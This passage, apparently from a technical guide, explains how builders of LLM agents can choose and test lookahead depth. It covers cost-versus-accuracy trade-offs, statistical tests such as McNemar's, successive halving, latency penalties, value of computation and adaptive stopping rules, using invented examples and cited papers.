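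A builder who compares each depth only with the next can stop at too shallow a depth. If a correct answer is worth $1.30, going from depth 1 to depth 2 adds 5.2 cents of value but costs 6 cents in tokens, so the builder would stop at depth 1. Going from depth 1 to depth 3 adds 13 cents of value and costs 12 cents, so depth 3 is better than depth 1. The builder should calculate the net value at every depth, or apply the step-by-step rule only to settings that no mixture of other settings beats.

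In this example, running the agent isn't worthwhile if a correct answer is worth less than $0.23. Depth 1 is best from there to $1.20, depth 3 from $1.20 to $4, and depth 4 above $4. A team that can't put an exact value on an answer can often still place it in one of these ranges. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, recommend such sensitivity tables because the best choice often stays the same over a wide range of values.

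They use the price of an error, which is the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. This is a better value for v when a wrong answer is harmful and not just useless. For medical diagnosis, they multiply the average malpractice payment by the chance that an error leads to a claim and get $333, although elsewhere they give the figure as about $1,000. Even a rough estimate can settle the choice. In the earlier price calculation with caching, going from depth 3 to depth 4 added $0.22 per task. An accuracy gain of 0.07 percentage points would justify that if avoiding an error is worth $333, but the gain would have to be 22 points if it is worth $1.

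### Why the bend in the curve is a poor guide

The "knee" of the curve, the point where it seems to flatten, is a poor substitute for the objective because its apparent position can change with the relative scale of the axes. That scale is arbitrary, since the two axes measure different things. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) criticises the same method in statistics, where analysts use it to choose the number of groups in a data set.

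The invented table shows how this happens. Suppose a chart uses the same length for one point of accuracy as for 1,000 tokens, and the builder stops where the slope falls below 45 degrees. The line from depth 0 to depth 1 is steeper than that, and the line from depth 1 to depth 3 rises at 40 degrees, so the knee is at depth 1. Doubling the chart's height steepens the second line to 59 degrees and moves the knee to depth 3.

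When you choose a chart's scale, you also implicitly choose how much a correct answer is worth. On the first chart, one point of accuracy is worth 1,000 tokens, so a correct answer is worth 100,000 tokens, or $1. On the second, a correct answer is worth $2. The net-value calculation also gives depth 1 at $1 and depth 3 at $2.

The location of the knee also depends on the range of depths measured. One common definition puts the knee at the point furthest above a straight line between the two ends of the curve. For the same agent, that point is depth 1 when the sweep covers depths 0 to 4, but depth 3 when it leaves out depth 0. The bend at four steps in MAXS could disappear if its sweep, which starts at three, included shallower settings.

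### What two more steps cost on MathVista

Comparing how much more computation the extra correct answers require is a better way to choose a depth than asking whether it is on the efficiency frontier. Zhang and colleagues call four steps the "efficiency frontier" on MathVista, where accuracy levels off. But a frontier is a set of settings, and six steps would also be on it if that depth solved even one more problem than the shallower settings.

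The token figures are probably totals for the 1,000 problems. If so, four steps used 20.5 million tokens. The main experiment scored 85.5% with four steps, or about 24,000 tokens per correct answer. Six steps used 10.2 million more tokens than four. The highest score on the plateau is 85.8%, so the extra tokens produced at most three more correct answers, or at least 3.4 million tokens for each.

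Each extra answer therefore took about 140 times as many tokens as the average one. The ratio holds however one reads the token figures, because an error by a constant factor would change both counts equally. If four steps actually scored 85.3% in this sweep, the lowest value on the plateau, there could be five extra answers at 2 million tokens each, 85 times the average.

Six steps may still be worthwhile for some teams. If the tokens of such a small model cost $0.20 per million, 3.4 million would cost $0.68, and many correct answers are worth more than that. The stronger objection is that six steps may not produce any more correct answers.

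### Check whether the difference is real

On MathVista, a gain of 0.3 points is well within the standard error of 1.1 points. Comparing the depths problem by problem can detect smaller differences, as the earlier sample-size calculation showed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in noise because it needs no extra runs.

McNemar's test is a simple way to do this. It uses only the tasks that are solved at one depth but not the other. If the depths are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been solved at either depth. Suppose that in the invented sweep, 40 tasks succeed only at depth 3 and 16 only at depth 2. If the depths were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Comparing the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give about 7%, which is much weaker evidence.

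The test also limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. If one setting solves m problems that the other fails, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 6. Srinivasan and Menzies point out that the smallest detectable gap on n problems is therefore 6/n, which is 0.6 percentage points for 1,000 problems and 12.5 for 48.

If one depth gets three more MathVista questions right than another, McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.25, however many questions the two depths disagree on. Even with five more right, the p-value can't be below 0.06. Zhang and colleagues used the test to compare MAXS with five other methods, and every p-value was below 0.001, but they didn't use it to compare depths.

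*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise caused by the model's random sampling from noise caused by the benchmark's choice of questions. Error bars based only on repeated runs leave out the second kind, so a depth curve can look smoother and more certain than it is.

Many published trade-offs fail these tests. Srinivasan and Menzies compared neighbouring settings on the frontiers of seven agent benchmarks. In 27 of 35 cases, there was not enough data to show that the more expensive setting was more accurate. On a set of 48 software tasks, the most accurate agent cost $170.78 to run, and one that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower. Even that gap was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

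Such settings may not be equally good. On the same tasks, the data could rule out a difference of more than 10 points for only 4.8% of pairs. The best estimate is still that the expensive agent is more accurate, so a team for which errors have serious consequences might reasonably pay for it.

It therefore helps to include the uncertainty when calculating the objective. In the invented sweep, suppose 24 tasks succeed only at depth 4 and 16 only at depth 3. The gain is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +5. At $5 per correct answer, the gain is worth between −$0.05 and +$0.25 per task, while the extra tokens cost $0.08. Depth 4 has the higher expected net value, but only by two cents per task, and it could easily be the worse choice. The choice hardly matters if the agent will run a few hundred times, but more testing is worth the money if it will run a million times.

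When correct answers are very valuable, a worthwhile gain can be too small to measure. If a correct answer is worth $100, the extra $0.22 for depth 4 in the earlier price calculation pays off if it raises accuracy by 0.22 percentage points. If the two depths differ on 5% of tasks, the team would need about 41,000 tasks to confirm that gain to two standard errors. It then has to rely partly on other evidence, such as whether deeper rollouts still change the agent's decisions for good reasons.

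### Confirm the choice on new tasks

The best score in a sweep over depths tends to be too high, just like the best candidate's score in a search. If five depths were equally good and each score had an independent error of one point, the best score would be 1.2 points too high on average. This overestimate is smaller when all depths run on the same tasks, but it doesn't disappear.

The remedy is to choose the depth on one set of tasks and report its accuracy on another. The builder should also run the runner-up or the current depth on the second set, to measure the improvement. If the builder changes the depth because of those results, the next report needs a third set of tasks.

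The new tasks have to resemble the agent's real work. Tasks from the same website or code repository can share features that make one depth look good, so it is safer to keep them all in the same set. A builder who wants the agent to work on unfamiliar websites should test it on websites that weren't used to choose the depth.

### Drop poor settings early

In the invented example, testing six depths on 400 tasks each would use 58.4 million tokens, or $584, which the team pays only once. If the team would otherwise have used depth 5, choosing depth 3 gains $0.14 per task when each correct answer is worth $2, so the test pays for itself after about 4,200 tasks.

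Racing methods reduce the number of runs in the sweep by giving more tasks to the settings that do well. In successive halving, the builder tests all settings on a few tasks, drops the worse half, tests the rest on more tasks, and repeats. For example, eight settings might run on 50 tasks each, the best four on another 100, and the best two on another 200. That takes 1,200 runs instead of the 2,800 needed to test all eight on 350 tasks.

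Srinivasan and Menzies tried this on recorded results from 34 agent runs on the 48 software tasks. Testing everything cost $5,400. Successive halving needed $354, or 6.6% of that, to reach an 80% success rate at choosing an agent that met the price limit and was statistically indistinguishable from the best agent that did. That target is lenient, and even with a quarter of the full budget, the method found the exact best agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices were only 1.4 points worse on average. The savings also depended on knowing the cost of each run in advance. With that knowledge, the method was the cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks, but without it, the method was the cheapest on only four.

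Their version gave each agent the same amount of money in a round, so expensive agents ran on fewer tasks, and some could be eliminated before running on any. In a depth sweep, this would put the deep settings at a disadvantage. Giving every setting the same tasks avoids the problem and allows paired tests. The race should also rank settings by the chosen objective. Ranking by accuracy alone could eliminate depth 1 in the first round, even if the team wants the lowest cost per correct answer.

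Very easy and very hard tasks rarely separate two settings, so a builder may also want to test only on tasks of medium difficulty. This can make the cost estimate too low, because hard tasks tend to be more expensive. In the software benchmark, tasks that fewer than 30% of runs solved cost 1.69 times as much per attempt as medium ones. Leaving out the easiest and hardest tasks made the estimated cost of the whole benchmark 20% too low. A builder who selects tasks this way should estimate cost from a separate random sample.

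### Tune depth together with width

The best depth depends on the number of candidates and rollouts, so each combination should be a separate point on the plot. With full-length rollouts, a budget of 12 written steps per decision allows 12 candidates at depth 0, six at depth 1, four at depth 2 or three at depth 3. It also allows four candidates at depth 1 with two rollouts each. Comparing these five settings shows which one uses the budget best, and the builder can repeat the comparison with a larger budget.

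Tuning one setting at a time can miss the best combination. A builder might find that depth 1 is best with one rollout per candidate, and that extra rollouts don't help at that depth. Depth 3 with three rollouts could still be better, because the results of longer rollouts vary more and so gain more from averaging. A race over a modest grid of settings would find that combination.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a different kind of width, with four partial solutions (beams) in parallel instead of one. This raised the cost by 180% to 250%, depending on the benchmark, and accuracy by less than 1.5 points. On OlympiadBench, cost rose by 210% and accuracy by 0.46 points, so each extra correct answer cost about 220 times as much as the average correct answer. On MathVista, the ratio was at least 140, about the same as for two more steps of depth. Beyond this agent's standard setting, extra beams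 and extra depth both improved accuracy very little relative to their cost.

The same grid should also include a setting with low reasoning effort at each depth. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark that Kapoor and colleagues tested for their leaderboard, though those models date from 2025.

### When time is the limit

Some agents have plenty of tokens and little time. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, add time to the objective:

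utility = accuracy − λ_T · tokens − λ_L · seconds,

where λ_T and λ_L set how much accuracy the user would give up to save a token or a second. They include both because the same number of tokens takes longer when steps have to run one after another.

Suppose each step in the invented example takes two seconds, a task has six decisions, and the user's time is worth $1 a minute. Each extra step of depth then adds 12 seconds, or $0.20, to every task. At $2 per correct answer, depth 1 becomes the best choice, as its net value falls from $1.06 to $0.66 while the net value of depth 3 falls from $1.14 to $0.34.

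Zellinger and Thomson measured how much waiting can affect such choices. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.01, if waiting cost nothing. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $10 a minute.

If the agent has a strict time limit, the builder can first rule out depths that are too slow. With two seconds per step and one second for scoring, depth 3 takes nine seconds per decision and depth 4 takes 11, so a 10-second limit allows at most depth 3. Averages can mislead here too, because parallel rollouts have to wait for the slowest one. If 95% of decisions must finish in time, the plot should show the 95th-percentile time.

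Another option is to set a time limit and let the search go as deep as it can. *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) does this to choose a tool from a large collection. A small language model predicts what each tool would return, how useful the result would be, how likely the call is to fail, and whether it would be instant, fast, slow or too slow. A Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions and subtracts a penalty for slow tools from each branch's score. The search always has a current best choice, so the program can stop it at any time.

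To test the latency predictions, Wu and colleagues replaced them with randomly shuffled ones. The average latency rose from 680 to 1,120 milliseconds, and the success rate fell from 78.5% to 75.2%. The increase in latency is 65%, although they write that it "more than doubles". The measurements come from tool execution logs, so they probably leave out the time spent on the search.

The algorithm also subtracts the predicted latency of each simulated tool call from its time budget, although a simulated call doesn't take that long. A builder who copies the design should time the search with a real clock and account for the tools' predicted latency separately.

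## Let the depth vary with the problem or the step

At a fixed depth, an agent simulates as far ahead for an obvious choice as for an uncertain one. Adaptive lookahead sets the depth for each problem or step, so the agent can save its tokens for the uncertain choices. But deciding how far to look also takes computation, and the agent can choose the wrong depth.

### When another simulated step repays its cost

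Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied decision theory to this problem in game programs. They proposed that a program should compute further only if the result might improve its choice by enough to justify the extra computation. Their Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method at the time, while examining far fewer positions. Both programs scored positions in the same way.

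For a lookahead agent, let μᵢ be the estimated chance that the task succeeds after candidate i, v the value of a success, and c the cost of one more simulation. The value of that computation is

VOC = v · ( E[max μᵢ′] − max μᵢ ) − c,

where μᵢ′ is the estimate after the simulation, and E averages over the results that the simulation might give. The agent should simulate if this value is positive.

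In the train ticket example, ticket A scores 0.85 at depth 1 and ticket B scores 0.70. Suppose the agent sees a one-in-nine chance that the hotel will refuse A's late arrival. A refusal would lower A's score to 0.05 and an acceptance would raise it to 0.95, which averages out to the present 0.85. If the agent simulates A's booking and sees a refusal, it buys B instead. The expected score of the ticket it buys is then

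(8/9) · 0.95 + (1/9) · 0.70 = 0.922,

a gain of 7.2 percentage points. If a successful trip is worth $5 and the simulation costs $0.02, the value of computation is $0.34. The simulation would stop being worthwhile only if the trip were worth less than 28 cents.

A simulation that can't change the choice has no value, even if it makes the scores more accurate. If the worst possible result lowered A's score to 0.75, the agent would still buy A. Simulation can be more useful when the scores are close. If A scored 0.60 and B 0.59, and a simulation were equally likely to raise or lower A's score by 0.30, it would add 14.5 points to the expected score of the chosen ticket.

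The formula assumes that the agent will act after at most one more computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) calls this rule myopic and points out that it tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. In the ticket example, the next step from depth 0 is the hotel search. That search leaves A ahead, so the rule gives it no value, and the agent stops before it reaches the booking that would reverse the choice. The paper also proves that whenever the rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy would continue too, so the rule never stops too late. A builder can reduce the problem by valuing the next two or three steps together.

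Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more simulations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one simulation. With A at 0.85, perfect information could add at most 0.15 to the chance of success, which is worth $0.75, so the limit is 37.5 simulations at $0.02 each. If A were at 0.99, the limit would be 2.5.

These calculations need scores that are real probabilities, and an LLM's scores often aren't. A builder can instead rerun saved decisions one step deeper and group them by the gap between the top two scores. Suppose that when the gap is more than 0.2, the extra step changes 2% of choices, and each change raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points on average. If a success is worth $5, the step is worth one cent and costs two. If the step changes 20% of the closer choices, with the same average improvement, it is worth 10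 cents for those. The builder should measure the improvement by real results, because the scorer tends to overrate the candidates it selects.

Measuring simulation on single decisions can also understate its value, as it did for Qwen-27B in Chen and Chen's experiment. A rule based only on those measurements could turn off simulation that helps over whole tasks.

### Choosing by the difficulty of the problem

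The simplest way to vary the effort is to set it once per problem. Snell and colleagues sorted their 500 mathematics questions into five equal groups by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. This grouping was a better predictor of which method would work than the difficulty labels supplied with the questions. For each group and budget, they chose the best method on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

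Choosing a search method this way came close to best-of-N or beat it with as little as a quarter of the computation, such as 16 solutions instead of 64. In another experiment, where the model revised its own answers, this approach did better with 64 solutions than best-of-N did with 256. The researchers varied the method and not only the lookahead depth, so the results don't show how much varying the depth alone would help.

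The savings don't count the computation used to estimate difficulty. The estimate requires sampling 2,048 attempts, which takes 128 times as much computation as the 16 solutions the method then uses. Snell and colleagues say a real system could reuse some of this work in the search, and they leave the trade-off to later research.

Their first estimate also needed the correct answers. To do without the answers, they averaged the reward model's scores over the same attempts. This worked about as well at small budgets but lost some of the benefit at large ones. An overconfident reward model would make hard questions look easy, and those questions would get the wrong treatment.

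A handful of attempts gives a much rougher estimate of difficulty. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 6% chance of failing all eight of eight attempts. If its chance is 5%, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight, so eight failures don't show whether the model can rarely solve the problem or can't solve it at all. In Snell and colleagues' experiment, beam search helped with the third and fourth difficulty groups, but no method made much progress on the hardest group.

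If the agent can restart the task and a reliable test can check the result, it doesn't need to predict difficulty. It can begin with a shallow setting and go deeper only after a failure. In the invented sweep used to choose a fixed depth, depth 1 solved 60% of tasks with 14,000 tokens each, and depth 3 solved 70% with 26,000. Trying depth 1 first and depth 3 on the failures would use

14,000 + 0.4 × 26,000 = 24,400 tokens

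per task and solve at least 70%. The saving is only 6%, and it could vanish if the failed tasks are longer than average. If depth 1 solved 90% of tasks, the same procedure would use 16,600 tokens.

### Stopping when the candidates agree

An agent can also decide during a task that further lookahead is unnecessary. Three methods do this without extra training. The table compares each method with a version that lacks its stopping rule. For φ-Decoding, that version also lacks a second rule. The Martingale row averages results from two benchmarks, while the other rows average five or six.

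| Method and model | Saving | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAXS, MiMo-VL-7B | 0.9% of tokens | 63.03% | 63.46% |
| MAXS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% of tokens | 41.60% | 42.85% |
| φ-Decoding, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20% of FLOPs | 57.85% | 59.53% |
| φ-Decoding, Mistral-7B | 45% of FLOPs | 44.52% | 47.57% |
| Martingale Foresight Sampling, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37% of FLOPs | 74.88% | 76.42% |

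MAXS stops looking ahead when the variance of the candidates' rewards falls to 0.002 or less, then writes the rest of the solution in a single pass. The savings depend heavily on how early this happens. In the six-step task from the cost calculations, with four candidates at depth 4, stopping after the second decision would save 45% of the written steps, compared with 4% after the fifth. The small savings in MAXS suggest that the rule rarely took effect early.

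That is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues' formulas should trigger it often. The candidates' rewards add up to 1, so they can't differ much. The even and uneven futures compared earlier had rewards of 0.54 and 0.46, with a variance of about 0.0015, which is below the threshold. The program may compute the rewards differently from the paper.

Similar rewards are also a doubtful reason to stop. More simulation is probably useless if every candidate leads to the same answer, but another step may be especially valuable if the candidates lead to different answers and the scorer can't yet separate them.

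φ-Decoding compares the content of the futures instead. It groups them into clusters and stops looking ahead when the largest cluster contains at least 70% of them. It also saves computation before simulating anything, by dropping candidates whose own probability is more than one standard deviation below the average. According to Xu and colleagues, dropping candidates saves about 20% of the computation in the early steps, and the stopping rule saves more later.

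They suggest that accuracy rose because the rules removed distracting rollouts. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, almost all of the gain came from three of the six benchmarks, and the other three changed by less than 0.3 points. The stopping rule needs tuning because it applies only after a minimum number of steps, which they set separately for each model and task. For LLaMA-3.1-70B on school mathematics, the minimum was seven steps and the maximum was eight, so the rule could save very little.

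Dropping improbable candidates can remove the one that lookahead was meant to find. In the ALFWorld game with the alarm clock, the model assigned a probability of 0.89 to picking up the phone, which was a mistake. Suppose it sampled that action three times and a better action, with a probability of 0.05, once. The cutoff would be 0.32, so the agent would drop the better action before simulating it.

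Martingale Foresight Sampling, by Li and colleagues, stops when no candidate step is expected to raise the model's confidence. This rule resembles the value of computation, but that value depends on whether simulating further will change the choice. Because the rule depends on expected gains in confidence, it will also stop when the model is steadily confident in a wrong answer.

Agreement can be misleading too, especially with few rollouts. Suppose each future independently has a 60% chance of heading for the same wrong answer. At least 70% of the futures then reach that answer, and the agent stops, in 48% of cases with four futures and 23% with 12. Real futures share mistakes, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence. φ-Decoding's standard version also groups futures by the words they use, so two futures can fall into one cluster even if their answers differ.

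A builder can measure how often a stopping rule is wrong by having the agent ignore it in a random 5% of cases and keep looking ahead. If the extra lookahead often leads to a better choice, the threshold lets the agent stop too early.

### Training an agent to choose its depth

Imagine-then-Plan, an agent by Liu and colleagues, imagines a single future. Before every action, it chooses K, the number of steps to imagine. K = 3 corresponds to depth 2, and with K = 0 the agent acts without imagining anything.

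One version needs no training of the agent itself and simply prompts the LLM to choose K. The other learns from recordings of expert play. These contain the expert's actions but don't say how far ahead the agent should look, so Liu and colleagues label each step with

K̃ = argmax over K of [ log p(a* | s, τ_K) − λK ],

where a* is the expert's action in state s, τ_K is an imagined future of K steps, and p is the probability that the initial agent gives to the expert's action after reading that future. The penalty λ is 0.2 per imagined step. The label is the K with the highest score, as in this invented example:

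| K | Probability of the expert's action | Logarithm | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.60 | 0.2 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.4 | −0.76 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 0.6 | −0.89 |

The label here is 2. Each extra step has to make the expert's action at least 22% more probable to offset its penalty. If the agent gives that action a probability above 82% without lookahead, the label is always 0.

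The labels may overstate how useful lookahead is. Liu and colleagues created the imagined futures by feeding the expert's own actions into the world model. If the resulting text reveals the action the agent is supposed to predict, that action's probability will rise even without any real foresight. During play, the agent has to imagine the results of its own actions, which may be wrong.

A small predictor on top of the LLM then learns the labels while the agent learns to copy the expert. Finally, reinforcement learning trains both with the reward

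r = r_env − λK − λ_step,

where r_env is the reward from the environment and λ_step is a penalty of 0.01 for each real step. The same λ of 0.2 is severe here. If winning a game pays 1, imagining five steps in the whole game cancels the reward.

### What the adaptive agent gained

Liu and colleagues measure cost with a normalized budget. If T(K) is the average number of tokens per game when the agent always imagines K steps, then

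NB(K) = [ T(K) − T(0) ] / [ T(K_max) − T(0) ].

The budget is 0 without lookahead and 1 when the agent always looks as far as possible. For an adaptive agent, average token use replaces T(K). A low budget can still mean a large increase in token use. If the agent used 10,000 tokens without lookahead and 60,000 at the maximum, a budget of 0.25 would mean 22,500 tokens, more than twice as many as without lookahead.

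On 140 ALFWorld games with Qwen3-8B, the prompted version solved 41.4% at a budget of 0.25, and the trained version solved 88.6% at 0.21. Three imagined steps was the best fixed setting, but adaptive lookahead solved more games with fewer tokens. Both versions also beat agents that chose K at random for each step.

The comparison with random depths doesn't isolate the choice of depth. Liu and colleagues compared the trained version with an agent that had only learned to copy the expert, so only the first had reinforcement learning. That training accounts for much of the result. Without it, Imagine-then-Plan solved 71.4% of games, one game more than an agent that copied the expert and didn't look ahead. Reinforcement learning also improved the agent's actions, so the 17-point gain can't all be due to better choices of K. A cleaner test would keep the trained agent and shuffle its chosen depths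 among the steps.

The Imagine-then-Plan experiments also included agents that had no world model but used a similar amount of computation. The best of these chose among several candidate actions and solved 36.4% of games without training and 78.1% with it, which is 5.0 and 10.4 percentage points less than Imagine-then-Plan. Some of these baselines look weak. The trained agent that made several attempts solved only 59.7%, while an agent trained to copy the expert solved 70.7% with a single attempt.

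Training the agent took 35.6 GPU-hours, and preparing the world model took about 27 more. The trained agent took a median of 14.2 seconds per decision. The builder still has to choose the maximum K, which Liu and colleagues set between 3 and 8 depending on task length.

### Deciding when to think

A related question is how often an agent should make a new plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of replanning as

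A_plan = E[ V(new plan) − V(old plan) ],

where V is the expected future reward under a plan. The agent should replan when this exceeds the cost in tokens, time and instability. Instability matters because an agent that keeps replacing imperfect plans may go back and forth without finishing anything.

In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, planning every few steps worked better than planning at every step or never, both in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, and in a game of finding a path through an unfamiliar network. In the path-finding game, the agent that planned at every step retraced its steps most often.

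When told to plan only when necessary, the models often planned always or never. Reinforcement learning alone didn't solve this for Llama-3.1-8B, which did worse when it could choose to plan than when it learned only to act. It first had to learn from 1,024 recorded games in which the 70B model planned every 2 to 12 steps. After both kinds of training, the 8B model scored 0.387 in Crafter, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and generated 85% fewer tokens.

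The two scores are almost equal, and only the smaller model had trained on the game. The experiment shows that a model may need examples before it can judge when further thought is useful, but it doesn't show how deep a rollout should be, because these agents wrote plans rather than comparing simulated futures.

The experiments in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* support this concern. For games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment and made no prediction errors, yet most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when they could use it. Across all tasks, which also included questions about images, some agents used a simulator less than 1% of the time. Agents misused the predicted futures in about 15% of cases, and performance fell by up to 5% when they could simulate or were forced to.

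Until an agent has shown that it can judge this well, the surrounding program can decide using facts that don't depend on the model's confidence. For example, it can require a deep rollout before any purchase or deletion and skip lookahead before a search. It can also look further ahead when an observation contradicts the existing plan, because Paglieri and colleagues expect replanning to become more valuable then.

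### When a fixed depth is the better choice

Before building an adaptive agent, it helps to calculate how much a perfect rule for choosing depth could save. Suppose that, in the invented sweep, depth 3 solves every task that depth 1 solves, plus another 10% of all tasks. A perfect rule would use depth 3 only for that 10%, solving 70% of tasks with an average of 15,200 tokens instead of 26,000. If a correct answer is worth $2 and a million tokens cost $10, the rule's net value would be $1.25 per task, compared with $1.14 for a fixed depth of 3.

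A realistic rule can easily lose those 11 cents. Suppose it uses 2,000 tokens per task, misses 30% of the tasks that need depth 3, and sends a third of the others to depth 3. The agent then solves 67% of tasks with 20,440 tokens, for a net value of $1.14, so the builder gains nothing and has another component to maintain.

Results from a sweep can also overstate what a perfect rule would save, because some tasks succeed at one depth and fail at another only by chance, which no rule can predict. To reduce this error, the builder can run each task twice at every depth, choose the best depth for each task from the first set of runs, and measure the gain on the second.

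*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that reasoning perfectly about when to compute would probably be worse than not reasoning about it at all, because it would reach the same solution using more computation. A limited amount of this reasoning can still be better than either extreme, which favours rules for when to compute that need almost no computation themselves.

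A fixed depth is the better choice when the best depth hardly differs between tasks, when rollouts take little compute, or when the agent will run too few times to justify tuning a variable one. It also suits agents with strict time limits, because every decision takes a similar amount of time. A shallow depth may be enough. Li and colleagues' survey of world models describes WMA, an agent that simulates only the immediate outcome of each candidate action and performs comparably to tree-search agents at a much lower cost.

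An adaptive rule is more promising when only a few decisions need deep lookahead, the agent can recognise them, and each rollout takes a lot of compute. A fair test compares the rule with the best fixed depth at the same average token use, including the tokens used to choose the depth. The rule's thresholds also need checking after every change of model or scorer, because the new scores may be closer together or further apart.
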